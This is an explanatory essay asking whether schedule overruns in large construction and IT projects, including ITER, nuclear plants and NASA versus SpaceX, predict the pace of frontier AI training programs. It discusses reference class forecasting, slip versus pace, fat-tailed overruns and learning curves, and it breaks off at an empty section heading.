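# Do delays in large construction projects predict the pace of AI training programs?

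## The question and the terms it needs

Large construction projects, such as dams, nuclear power stations and railways, usually finish later than their builders planned. When a builder gives a completion date for a new project, forecasters look up how far similar past projects overran and push the date back to match. This method is called reference class forecasting, and the past projects are the reference class. Developing an advanced AI system now takes specialised buildings, a great deal of electricity and a very large budget, so it looks, at least from the outside, like another large construction project.

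Whether construction delays predict the pace of AI programs matters to anyone whose plan depends on that pace. On December 2, 2026, seven European countries and the European Commission launched a joint laboratory that pools public computing capacity with private investment, according to the French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The laboratory has more than €1 billion to begin with and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Two days before the launch, the EU's special envoy for AI industrial strategy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). If the laboratory ran as late as ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, it would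 miss that window by years. Other plans need speed for the sake of safety. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) favours a multinational project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people), partly because a long lead over rivals would let the project pause for a few months at a dangerous moment. A slow project would not have that lead. Pooling chips should speed up such a project and bureaucracy should slow it down, but *Should there be just one western AGI project* leaves open which effect would be larger.

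### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model close to the limit of what anyone can currently build. It consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A huge set of numbers, called weights or parameters, determines the strength of those connections. During training, software sets the weights automatically. It repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce those mistakes.

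Before committing a large computer to training, researchers train small models to compare designs and mixtures of data, and they keep what helps. Meanwhile, other staff gather text, images and code, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a form that a model can learn from. The next stage is pretraining, a very large computation in which the model acquires broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

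Post-training turns the resulting base model into something useful. Developers train it further on examples from a particular field, or let it attempt tasks and reward the good answers. People can judge the answers, or an automatic check can do so in mathematics and programming. Developers alternate rounds of this training with tests until the model meets their specification. For release, engineers connect the model to a chat window, web access, filters against harmful output and whatever else the product needs. ChatGPT, for example, is a product built around models such as GPT-5. Developers keep updating the model after release, which they can do without repeating pretraining.

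The time it takes to train a model can mean the length of one pretraining run, the interval between releases, or the whole effort since the first small experiment. A training run is one continuous job, while a training program is the entire sequence of experiments, runs and releases by which a developer improves its models. The distinction has become more important because developers can make progress between large pretraining runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how, since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computation at the time of use.

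All of this consumes compute, which means both the processing capacity of the chips and the number of operations a job uses. The chips that share a training run must exchange results constantly, so engineers link them by a fast network into a cluster, which is in effect a single machine. A data center is the building or group of buildings around the cluster, with its power supply and cooling. Some developers train on their own clusters and others rent from a provider. Either way, a data center is a construction project, because somebody has to find land, secure a grid connection and pour concrete. A training run is a job that computers carry out inside the finished building. A large AI program depends on both, but the comparison with construction will seem far more natural to someone picturing the building than to someone picturing the run.

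### Measuring time against a plan

A project is late only in relation to some plan. The dated plan that serves as the yardstick is the baseline, and schedule slip is the extra time as a share of the time that the baseline allowed:

slip = (actual duration − planned duration) ÷ planned duration

The U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, expects managers to keep a baseline schedule and compare the current schedule with it. It lists this practice as one sign of a well-run project in *Four Characteristics Of A Reliable Schedule*, which draws on the agency's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015).

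The choice of baseline schedule can determine whether a project counts as late, because projects revise their plans and a revised plan is easier to meet. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that the sixth of nine sections of ITER's reactor vessel was installed in July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule. That schedule was a recent revision, and the section was many years late by the dates ITER's members first agreed on.

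*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026), a study of cost overruns on some 11,000 projects, measures each overrun against the estimate in force at the final investment decision, when the owner commits to build. The purpose of this baseline is to test whether the people who made the decision were well informed. Overruns would be significantly higher if measured from an early feasibility study or a draft business case. The same convention suits schedules and can also be used for AI, with the plan in force when somebody commits the money as the baseline.

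A delay to one task does not always delay the project. Suppose a developer needs a new data center, which takes 18 months, and a clean set of training data, which takes six, and starts on both at once. The data can be a year late without delaying the start of training, but each month lost on the data center delays it by a month. The data center is on the critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay moves the project's finish date.

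Lead time is the interval between committing to buy or build something and being able to use it. If a supplier quotes three years for a generator and delivers it on time, the generator has a long lead time but no slip.

Pace is how much a program achieves per calendar year, regardless of its plan. It is easy to confuse with slip, and the confusion is most misleading when someone compares programs of very different lengths.

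### Late and slow

In a hypothetical example, program A plans to finish in 10 years and takes 15. Program B plans 4-month development cycles, and each takes 6 months.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Planned duration | 10 years | 4 months per cycle |
| Actual duration | 15 years | 6 months per cycle |
| Slip | 50% | 50% |
| Completions in 15 years | 1 | 30 |

Both programs slip by 50%, but B finishes thirty times in the 15 years that A takes to finish once. If its cycles had run on time, B would have finished 45 times. In general, a program whose every cycle slips by a fraction *s* completes 1/(1 + *s*) of the cycles planned for a given period, or two thirds for a slip of 50%.

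Slip depends on what the planners promised, so they can remove it by changing the plan. If B's managers notice that their cycles take six months and start planning for six, the slip drops to zero but the cycles take just as long. A program that planned for 15 years and took 15 would also have no slip, yet it would be as slow as A.

A comparison of pace has to state what each cycle delivers, because B's thirty completions may not amount to thirty times A's achievement. One of B's cycles might yield a minor update, while A's single completion might be a working power station. B still has the advantage that its staff get a result after six months and can use it to change the next cycle, whereas A's builders may not learn until year 15 whether the whole project works.

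Competition further complicates the difference between late and slow. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues against founding a joint AI laboratory on the model of CERN, the European particle physics centre. In the discussion of that essay, a reply drafted with the AI model Claude predicts that such a new laboratory would stay two to three generations of models behind the leaders unless they paused. The prediction does not depend on slip, so the laboratory could meet every date in its plan and still trail.

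### The inference and the reply to it

Comparisons between AI and fusion have been around for some time. The forum post *AGI is at least as far away as nuclear fusion* dates from a period when its writer could put the largest AI projects at tens of millions of dollars; developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions. The post reasoned from the state of the science: fusion researchers agreed on the rules that govern their machine, and AI researchers did not. The argument from construction delays is a different one. It grants that the builders know roughly what to build, and it predicts trouble from the kind of project they have taken on:

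1. Large one-off projects usually finish well after their baseline date.
2. A frontier AI program is a large one-off project.
3. Therefore a frontier AI program will finish well after its baseline date.
4. Therefore its progress will be slow.

"One-off" here means tailor-made for one context, as most nuclear power plants and hydroelectric dams are. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call such projects bespoke. The opposite is a modular project, such as a solar farm, which repeats one standard unit, the solar cell, as many times as its owner wants.

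Putting AI in the same class as reactors and dams resembles what forecasters do in other young fields. Planners of fusion power stations, for example, have no finished ones to learn from. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how programs such as Britain's STEP therefore assemble a mixed reference class from fission plants, big scientific facilities including ITER and CERN, space missions and major transport schemes. They then correct their own early estimates by the overruns in that class. The paper questions whether patterns of risk carry over from one field to another, but treats the method as the only practical one for now. A large public AI program would also have hardly any finished predecessors. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage names ITER, the International Space Station and the satellite consortium Intelsat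 among the possible analogies for one.

What counts as the "project" is less clear. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an allied program as a series of separate decisions, made roughly every one to two years, each to fund a new cluster or training run. Such a program would have a series of finish dates, and its planners could set a new baseline at each decision.

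The inference from lateness to slow progress depends on an unstated assumption that the program's cycles were already long or that the delay is large enough to make them long. Program B is late but meets neither condition. A person can therefore accept that a program is late while rejecting the claim that it is slow, or the reverse.

The reply to the inference appeals to the way training works:

1. Training cycles are short.
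2. A failed training run is cheap to retry.
3. A developer can buy compute ready-made and need not wait for anyone to build it.
4. Therefore the record of construction delays does not carry over to AI programs.

Short cycles affect pace by limiting how much calendar time an overrun adds. A four-month plan can overrun by half as easily as a ten-year one, but it then finishes two months late instead of five years. Quick retries affect slip, because a failure that loses a few days cannot by itself delay a plan by years. The claim about compute concerns the critical path. If a developer can rent a working cluster, data center construction is not on its critical path, and the lead time is only the time needed to sign a contract and move the work. If it cannot, the program has to wait for a building, and the record of construction delays applies to that wait however short the training cycles are.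 A program with six-month cycles, a data center two years behind schedule and no other chips to train on completes no training runs during those two years.

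## How late large construction projects run, and why

The argument from construction delays starts with the claim that large one-off projects usually finish well after their baseline date. The evidence for this is good, although more of it concerns cost than time. Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries, measuring cost overruns from the final investment decision and excluding inflation. A cost ratio of 1.00 means a project met its budget, and 2.00 means it cost twice its budget.

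| Project type | Projects | Mean cost ratio | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 1.39 | 27% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 55% |
| Olympics | 21 | 2.57 | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 3.33 | 52% |

Some of these rows are based on few projects, so the exact order at the bottom means little. The sample may also be skewed. It includes only projects with reliable written records, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that organisations with good records manage their projects better than most. If so, the typical project does worse than the table suggests. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because Flyvbjerg found it much easier to get information about failed megaprojects than about successful ones, according to a summary of his earlier research, Social Science Space's *What You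 Should Know About Megaprojects and Why* (2023).

The best comparison of schedule overruns by project type is a study of 662 energy projects built between 1936 and 2024, by Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University. Nuclear plants overran their schedules by 64% on average and geothermal plants by 58.8%, while solar projects finished close to plan, according to Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls*. Geothermal plants went only 20.7% over budget, so cost overruns are a poor proxy for schedule overruns. Laura Hurley wrote in the university's account of the study that the average project took almost two years longer than planned. pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025) puts the average delay at 40% of the planned time, but that figure is probably the cost overrun, which Hurley also puts at 40%.

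In an article for the Cato Institute, Flyvbjerg gave a rough estimate that one in ten megaprojects (projects costing about a billion dollars or more) finishes on schedule.

### Why the average misleads

Ten hypothetical projects overran their schedules by 0, 10, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50, 70, 120 and 275%. The average overrun is 64%, the same as for the nuclear plants Sovacool and Ryu studied, but seven of the ten had smaller overruns. The worst project accounts for more than two fifths of the total, and without it the average would be 41%. A distribution has a fat tail when extreme cases are common enough to dominate the average. Someone who plans for the average overrun in such a class will usually allow too much time and occasionally far too little.

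Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured how fat the tails of their cost data are by fitting a Pareto distribution to the projects that went over budget. Under this distribution, the chance that a project's cost ratio exceeds *x* is

P(ratio > *x*) = (*m* ÷ *x*)^α

where *m* is the point at which the tail begins and α describes how quickly large overruns become rare. A smaller α means a fatter tail. For solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines taken together, α came out at 2.63. For the other 19 types it was 0.97.

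With an α of 2.63, about 16% of the projects whose ratio passes a given level in the tail also pass twice that level, and 0.2% pass ten times that level. With an α of 0.97, the shares are 51% and 11%. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean. Real projects have finite costs, but the average of past projects never settles down, because a larger sample can always include a new project with a ratio large enough to shift it.

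The contrast between the two groups is probably less clean than these numbers suggest. Just over half of the projects in the second group are IT projects, so its α does not describe construction alone. The four types in the first group also have the four lowest average overruns in the table. Flyvbjerg and colleagues chose them because each consists of repeated standard units, but they already knew the ranking when they chose, and there is no accepted way to measure how modular a project is. They ask other researchers to repeat the test on new data.

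Delays presumably have thinner tails than costs. The Sydney Opera House went 1,400% over budget, but a ten-year project with the same overrun in time would take 150 years, and its owner would abandon it long before then. The warning about averages still holds for schedules, but an α estimated from costs should not be used directly to forecast dates.

### Where the delays come from

Builders make each bespoke part for the first time. Flyvbjerg told Inside Climate News, in *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*, that people are very bad at getting things right the first time and learn by trial and error. A solar farm builder installs the same panel thousands of times and can correct a mistake on the second day, while a dam builder may discover a mistake after pouring the concrete. Sovacool and Ryu found that experience reduced overruns in solar and wind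 power after 1976 but not in nuclear power, where designs and safety requirements grew more complex faster than builders learned.

A problem in one part of a project can spread to other parts that depend closely on it. Engineers call a unit a module if its elements are strongly connected to each other and only weakly connected to the rest of the system, so a fault in a module stays mostly inside it. In a reactor, by contrast, a pipe that is slightly too wide may force changes to the supports, the shielding and the order in which crews install them. Even without such changes, assembly has to wait for the last part to arrive. If a step needs ten components and each independently has a 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all ten do is 35%.

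Many large projects also provide no benefit until the last component is finished. The owner of a solar farm can sell electricity from the first panels while crews install the rest, but a half-built dam holds back no water. An owner who stops early gets nothing for the money already spent, which is a strong reason to continue a failing project. Flyvbjerg lists this kind of lock-in among the typical problems of megaprojects, and it helps to explain why some very late projects are finished rather than abandoned.

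The longer a project runs, the more likely it is to be hit by a serious outside shock, such as a pandemic, a supplier's bankruptcy or a change of government. If the chance of such a shock is 5% each year, a one-year project has a 5% chance of at least one, and a ten-year project has a 40% chance. If the ten-year project slips to 15 years, its chance rises to 54%. Delay therefore makes further delay more likely, which is one plausible source of the fat tail.

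The remaining cause of delay is an unrealistic schedule. Planners tend to be optimistic and to think their project is unique, so that other projects' troubles do not apply to it. Some also deliberately understate cost and time to win approval, which Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that underestimating does some good, because nobody would start large projects if they knew the true cost. A project with an impossible deadline will finish late even if the work goes perfectly. Some of the recorded delay in construction therefore reflects bad estimates rather than slow building.

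### ITER

ITER has suffered from all of these. It is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a gas so hot that atomic nuclei fuse. Gas that hot is a plasma, and "first plasma" is when the machine first produces one. The harder milestone is operation with deuterium and tritium, the forms of hydrogen that would fuel a power station. China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States founded the ITER organisation by treaty in 2006, and each supplies parts of the machine.

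| Date of plan | Start of operation | Deuterium–tritium operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | |
| 2011 | 2019 | |
| 2012 | 2020 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

Most of these dates come from Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. The 2027 date comes from ITER's website, as quoted in the forum thread *Latest Update on ITER's First Plasma*. Physics World and heise online's *ITER to be given a new timetable* both give the original target as 2016, while World Nuclear News gives 2018. If the original target was 2016, ITER's planned start was ten years away in both 2006 and 2024.

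Hundreds of engineers, technicians and schedulers worked on the 2016 revision for nearly 18 months, reconciling information from manufacturers in more than twenty countries, according to ITER's *First plasma* (2016). The ITER Council, made up of the project's members, called the resulting date of December 2025 "challenging but technically achievable" and was encouraged that the project had met all its milestones to date (ITER, *It's now official*, 2016). Physics World reported that the US Department of Energy considered 2025 unrealistic and thought 2028 more likely, but even 2028 was years too early.

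ITER's worst physical problems arose in two components, the wall of the plasma chamber and the thermal shields. The wall consists of nine 440-tonne steel wedges, four made in South Korea and five in Europe. On some wedges, the edges that crews must weld together had the wrong shape. According to *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (Barabaschi, 2025), welders added metal to the edges by hand, and machinists then cut them to size with portable milling machines that ITER's engineers had to develop for the job. The thermal shields, which sit between the chamber and its extremely cold magnets, leaked because corrosion had cracked their cooling pipes. Removing the cracks was impractical, so workers replaced the pipes.

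Each wedge is installed as part of a module that also contains a thermal shield and two magnet coils, so a fault in any of these parts holds up the whole module. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, warned that repairs would take "months, even years", according to Nuclear Engineering International. Module assembly restarted in September 2024, and four of the wedges were fully repaired by mid-2025.

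The pandemic also delayed ITER by closing factories and holding up inspections, and in early 2022 the French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly over concerns about radiation shielding. But World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline to be submitted in June* reported Barabaschi's statement that the project would have missed the 2016 timeline even without the pandemic and the defects. Alain Becoulet of ITER listed "unrealistic plans" among the reasons for the new schedule.

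That schedule, Baseline 2024, is still in force, and the project is doing well against it. Physics World reported that the Council had accepted it as a working reference by early July 2024, and according to ITER (2026), the Council praised the project's progress under it in June 2026. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported in October that Europe had finished the last of its wedges. On November 25 and 26, crews lowered the seventh of nine modules into a gap between two others, with less than 5 centimetres to spare on each side. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) cites an estimate that the project is about six months ahead. ITER now expects to have all nine modules in place by early spring 2027, rather than mid-2027 as it expected in July. ITER (2025) noted that installing the modules is on the critical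 path, so the six months are a real gain if the later stages also keep to time. The next stage is to align the wedges and weld them into one sealed chamber.

### Turning a record into a date

Reference class forecasting ignores most of the detail that ITER's schedulers worked through. The forecaster extends the new project's planned duration by an amount that would have covered most of the overruns in the class. The exact share depends on how much risk the owner can bear.

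If a new project like the ten imaginary ones starts in January 2027 and is planned to take ten years, their overruns can be used to estimate when it will finish. Half of them overran by 30% or less and half by 40% or more, so adding 35%, the midpoint, gives an even chance of finishing by the middle of 2040. An owner who wants to be right eight times in ten has to add 70% and plan for January 2044, or add 120% and plan for January 2049 to be right nine times in ten. The builders' date of January 2037 allows for no overrun, and only one of the ten past projects finished without one.

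Sovacool and Ryu's nuclear average gives a cruder correction, which can be tried on ITER. In June 2016, ITER's plan allowed nine and a half years to first plasma. Adding 64% makes it about fifteen and a half years, which puts first plasma at the start of 2032. That is much closer to the current date of 2034 than either the schedulers' 2025 or the Department of Energy's 2028. The test isn't fair, because the average includes projects that finished after 2016, so nobody could have used it then. Still, it is some evidence that a crude comparison with other projects can give a better estimate than a very thorough plan.

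Applying the same correction to Baseline 2024 would move the start of operation from 2034 to about 2040, but whether to apply it is harder to decide. ITER has now made many, perhaps all, of the parts that nobody had made before. Manufacturers finished the last of the superconducting magnets in 2025, after about 17 years of work. The planners have also allowed more time for testing, and if they have already corrected their optimism, adding 64% would correct it twice. However, ITER was also meeting its milestones in 2016, when the Council endorsed a date that turned out to be nine years too early, so two good years are weak evidence about the next eight. A sensible forecast probably lies between 2034 and 2040.

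The choice of reference class usually matters more than the arithmetic. A forecaster would stretch a ten-year plan to sixteen years based on nuclear plants, but leave it at ten based on solar farms. There is no obvious choice for AI, and the 23 project types in the table do not even include data centers.

### Does slip depend on the baseline?

How late ITER is depends, at least in part, on which plan one picks. The table below measures each slip from the year of the plan.

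| Plan and milestone | Planned date | Date now expected | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 plan, start of operation | 2016 | 2034 | 180% |
| 2016 plan, start of operation | 2025 | 2034 | 100% |
| 2016 plan, full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 18% |
| 2016 plan, deuterium–tritium | 2035 | 2039 | 21% |
| 2024 plan, start of operation | 2034 | 2034 | 0% |

Part of the spread comes from a change in what counts as the start of operation. The first plasma scheduled for 2025 was a brief, low-energy test, after which crews would have gone back to installing major components. In the new plan they install those components first, and 27 months of research follow the start of operation, according to ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024). Günter (2024) warned in *The implications of the new ITER schedule* that the new baseline is not comparable with the old one. The nine-year delay to the start of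 operation therefore overstates how far the project has slipped since 2016, and the delays of three and four years to the later milestones are a better guide. Those milestones are still in the future and may move again.

The rest of the spread comes from replacing old plans with new ones. A forecaster can deal with this by measuring every project from the same stage. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the final investment decision for all 23 project types, so a favourable choice of baseline cannot explain why nuclear plants do so much worse than solar farms in their data. The new project's estimate has to come from that stage too. Estimates usually grow between an early feasibility study and the investment decision, so the correction will be too small if the forecaster applies it to the study. For ITER, the closest equivalent to an investment decision is the 2006 treaty. Measured from then, its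 schedule has slipped by 180%, or by 133% if the original target was 2018, both at least twice the nuclear average.

No choice of baseline changes the calendar. If ITER starts on its current date, 28 years will have passed since the treaty.

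## Whether software or repetition protects a project from delay

Any project belongs to several reference classes. A frontier AI program is a software project, a purchase of very expensive machinery and research with an uncertain result, and its staff often did something similar the year before. Each description gives different past projects to compare it with, and so a different forecast.

Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) recommends a class broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable with the new project. A planner of an ordinary railway can meet both requirements, but they conflict for AI because very few organisations have trained a frontier model. The most comparable class is therefore tiny, and every larger class includes projects that differ from AI in ways that could matter.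 According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), choosing the class "involves both art and science", and a forecast based on past projects can miss an extreme outcome that has no precedent.

*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) retells the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's story of an expert in curriculum planning who forecast the same project twice, first from its details and then from the record of similar projects. The two forecasts were very different, and a different choice of similar projects could have produced a third.

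We might forecast less delay for AI if we compared it with software or with organisations that repeat their work, rather than with reactors. The software comparison is plausible because a trained model is software, and the other because developers train one model after another.

### Software projects

On average, IT projects go further over budget than tunnels or rail projects, even though software needs no physical construction and programmers can correct it after release. In the cost data that Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected on 23 project types, the 5,360 IT projects have a mean cost ratio of 1.73, compared with 1.36 for tunnels and 1.39 for rail. Only 18% of the IT projects went more than 50% over budget, compared with 27% of rail projects and 28% of tunnels, so a small number of very large overruns raises the IT average.

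*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at the IT projects that went more than 50% over budget. According to Percival's newsletter summary of the study, these projects went 453% over on average. They make up 18% of all the IT projects, so they add about 83 percentage points to the overall average overrun. Since that average is only 73%, the other IT projects must have come in about 12% under budget on average.

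The same study fitted a separate tail to each project type, and only IT had an α of 1 or less. Dams, railways and reactors each have a finite mean, so software is probably the reason the 19 less modular types together have an α of 0.97 and such an unstable average.

Most of this evidence concerns money, but *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) also covers time. It uses records of 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half from US government agencies and half from companies. The median project cost exactly what its planners had estimated, but the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8. In the worst case, a job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000. Tiny jobs like this one do not explain the fat tail of cost overruns, because the tail looked much the same when the researchers divided the projects into three groups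 by size.

Planned and actual durations were available for 962 of the projects, and a power law fitted these as well. The published exponents are larger by one than the α defined earlier because the formula is written differently. In the earlier form, α is 1.3 for cost and 2.3 for time. This means that about 41% of projects whose ratio of actual to planned cost passes a given level in the tail also pass twice that level, compared with only 20% for time, which supports the guess that delays have thinner tails than cost overruns. But the tail for time starts at projects that took just 8% longer than planned. On the fitted curve, nearly half of the projects beyond that point overran by more than 50%, and about a quarter took more than twice as long as planned.

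The typical public-sector IT project in Budzier and Flyvbjerg's *Overspend?* (2012) met its budget but finished 24% late. The study covered 1,355 projects with an average budget of $130 million and an average duration of 35 months. Three of the older surveys that Flyvbjerg and colleagues reviewed in 2022 found average delays of 22% or 23%, but a fourth, of 106 projects at one company, found that projects took twice as long as planned on average.

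Budzier and Flyvbjerg also found that the projects with the largest cost overruns had only moderately worse delays. These projects, 18% of the total, typically cost 130% more than planned and took 41% longer. The earlier article *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reports a longer average delay, almost 70%, for the worst sixth of 1,471 projects.

A forecaster who treats AI as software would add about six months to a two-year plan, while one who used the 64% average delay for nuclear plants would add fifteen. The true gap is probably smaller, because the six months come from a typical project and the fifteen from an average that includes extreme delays. Differences in scale also weaken the comparison, since half of the projects in the 2022 study had budgets below about $700,000 and hardly any were as expensive as developing a frontier model. The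 study also omits abandoned projects, which presumably include some of the worst.

### How one fault spreads

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think software projects go so badly wrong because their parts depend on each other. They compare a large IT system to a forest. Lightning strikes one clump of trees and the fire burns every clump connected to it, so the damage depends much more on the connections than on the lightning.

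They tested the idea in a simulation of a project with 300 components, each of which should cost one unit. About half the components affect no others. Most of the rest affect between one and five, but one affects 25 and another affects 75. The program picks a component at random and makes it overrun by a random amount, up to 280 units. It then applies the same overrun to every component that depends on that one, and to every component that depends on those.

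If the faulty component costs 100 extra units and nothing depends on it, the project costs 400 units instead of 300. If it is the component that affects 75 others, all 76 overrun by 100 units, and the project costs at least 7,900. Across 5,000 runs, the totals followed a power law, even though initial faults of every size were equally likely.

The simulation shows that connections between components could produce the fat tail. It is weaker evidence that they do, because the researchers built the two highly connected components into the model and assumed that a fault spreads at full strength. They based the uneven connections on studies of real IT systems but did not test the mechanism on real projects.

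If the explanation is right, dividing a program into shorter projects should help only when it also cuts the connections between them. The evidence on length is mixed. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that each additional year of project length added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost overrun, while the 2022 study found no significant difference between short, medium and long projects. The 2022 sample is larger, but Budzier and Flyvbjerg's public-sector projects were closer in size to an AI program.

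Buying standard software instead of writing it does not seem to help either. In the public-sector data, about a quarter of standard-software projects went more than 25% over budget, compared with 18% of bespoke ones, possibly because a standard package still has to work with its owner's other systems. The projects whose own staff described them as unique were three times as likely to have a very large cost overrun, which is a reason to be cautious about treating AI as too unusual to compare with other projects.

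### Building software in small steps

Software teams can organise their work in ways that a dam builder cannot. In a sequential project, a team completes analysis, design, programming and testing one at a time, in that order. In a flexible project, it builds the system in parts or successive versions and uses feedback on each to improve the next. Frontier AI development looks more like a flexible project, since developers keep testing and updating their models.

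The 2022 study could not separate the two kinds, but it cites a small comparison that did. Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen (2005), in *A Comparison of Software Project Overruns*, interviewed the managers of 42 projects at Norwegian companies and checked the estimates and results against company records. Their baseline was the estimate in force when the team decided to start building.

| | Flexible (19 projects) | Sequential (23 projects) |
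|---|---|---|
| Mean overrun in hours worked | 24% | 55% |
| Median overrun in hours worked | 1% | 60% |
| Mean overrun in calendar time | 14% | 34% |
| Median overrun in calendar time | 6% | 11% |

The difference in hours worked was statistically significant, but the difference in calendar time was not. If the method had no effect on delay, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in three. With only 42 projects, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Flyvbjerg and colleagues give smaller average delays, 10% and 15%, because the figures they quote are based on each overrun as a share of the actual duration instead of the planned one.

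Every project started with a list of expected functions, and both groups delivered slightly more than they had promised. The flexible teams therefore did not gain their advantage by delivering less to meet deadlines. The two groups also had projects of similar size and made their estimates in similar ways. However, the companies chose their own methods, so something else may explain the result. Several managers of flexible projects credited good communication with the client, which might have helped under either method. The projects were also very small, taking about six months on average, and it is uncertain whether the benefit would carry over to a program with thousands of staff.

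### NASA and SpaceX

The best test of repetition comes from spaceflight. In *How to Solve Big Problems*, Ansar and Flyvbjerg (2022) compared 181 NASA missions from 1963 to 2019 with 22 SpaceX missions from 2002 to 2021. They chose the two because both put cargo into space but organise the work very differently. NASA traditionally designed each mission as a one-off, while SpaceX reuses and improves a set of shared parts and procedures, which Ansar and Flyvbjerg call a platform. Its Falcon 9 rocket, for example, had major upgrades in 2013, 2015 and 2018.

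| | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first successful launch | 82.3 months | 49.2 months |
| Projects that finished late | 9 in 10 | 10 in 10 |
| Mean slip | 57.2% | 39.8% |
| Median slip | 34.8% | 28.8% |
| Mean cost overrun | 90.0% | 1.1% |

SpaceX was much faster than NASA, and the difference in duration is far too large to be chance. But all 15 SpaceX projects with schedule data finished late. Their average slip was lower than NASA's, but if the two organisations were equally prone to slip, chance would produce a difference at least this large about half the time.

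By a rough calculation, most of SpaceX's speed advantage over NASA came from planning shorter schedules. Dividing the average durations by the average slips suggests that SpaceX planned about 35 months for a project and NASA about 52. If SpaceX had slipped as badly as NASA, its projects would have taken about 55 months, still 27 months less than NASA's. Repetition seems to have improved SpaceX's pace, but there is no good evidence that it helped the company finish on time.

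Fifteen projects are too few to rule out a real difference in punctuality, and Ansar and Flyvbjerg recommend repeating the test on a larger sample. They also use different baselines, measuring NASA's projects from the final investment decision and SpaceX's from the award of a customer contract, when the work is usually better understood. Ansar and Flyvbjerg acknowledge that this probably favours SpaceX. They checked that it could not explain the much larger gap in cost overruns, but it might explain all of the small gap in schedule slip.

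It is also hard to separate repetition from the other differences between the two organisations. SpaceX started four decades later, often worked for a fixed price, and could learn from NASA's earlier work. One-off projects can be fast too. Ansar and Flyvbjerg call the Apollo program a true one-off, and it flew its first crew in October 1968, about seven years after President Kennedy proposed the Moon landing to Congress, and landed on the Moon the next year. It cost $25.4 billion at the prices of the time, and the money ran out after six landings.

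Ansar and Flyvbjerg think SpaceX's delays are partly deliberate, because Elon Musk, who runs the company, sets very optimistic dates to motivate staff and attract customers and investors. If so, the delays partly result from how SpaceX chooses its targets.

### Learning curves

Repetition can speed up work because people get better at tasks they have done before. In the 1930s the American engineer Theodore Wright noticed that each time the total number of aircraft built doubled, the labour needed for one more aircraft fell by 20%. Economists call this pattern a learning curve, and the 20% is the learning rate. With that rate, the cost of the *n*th unit is

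cost of unit *n* = cost of unit 1 × 0.8^(log₂ *n*)

where log₂ *n* is the number of doublings needed to get from one unit to *n*. Reaching the 64th unit takes six doublings, and 0.8 multiplied by itself six times is 0.26, so the 64th unit costs 26% of the first.

| Unit | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 8th | 16th | 32nd | 64th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, with the first at 100 | 100 | 80 | 64 | 51 | 41 | 33 | 26 |

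The savings come quickly at first and then slow down. The second unit lowers the cost by 20, while the last 32 units together lower it by only 7. An organisation that builds three or four units gets part of the benefit, but one that builds a single unit gets none.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues put the usual learning rate between 5% and 30%, depending on the technology. After six doublings of output, the 64th unit costs 74% of the first at a rate of 5%, but only 12% at a rate of 30%. Solar panels have a rate of about 20%, the same as Wright's aircraft. Nuclear power has generally had a negative learning curve, with plants becoming more expensive as the industry built more of them. Building more units therefore helps only if the builders can repeat what they did last time.

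A learning curve also helps explain how SpaceX could be both fast and late. Suppose a team's first rocket takes 100 weeks and its eighth takes 51, in line with the table. If the managers planned 75 weeks for the first and 38 for the eighth, both rockets were about a third late. The delay persisted even though the team almost doubled its speed, because the managers had shortened their schedules by about the same proportion.

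### The health service and the iPhone

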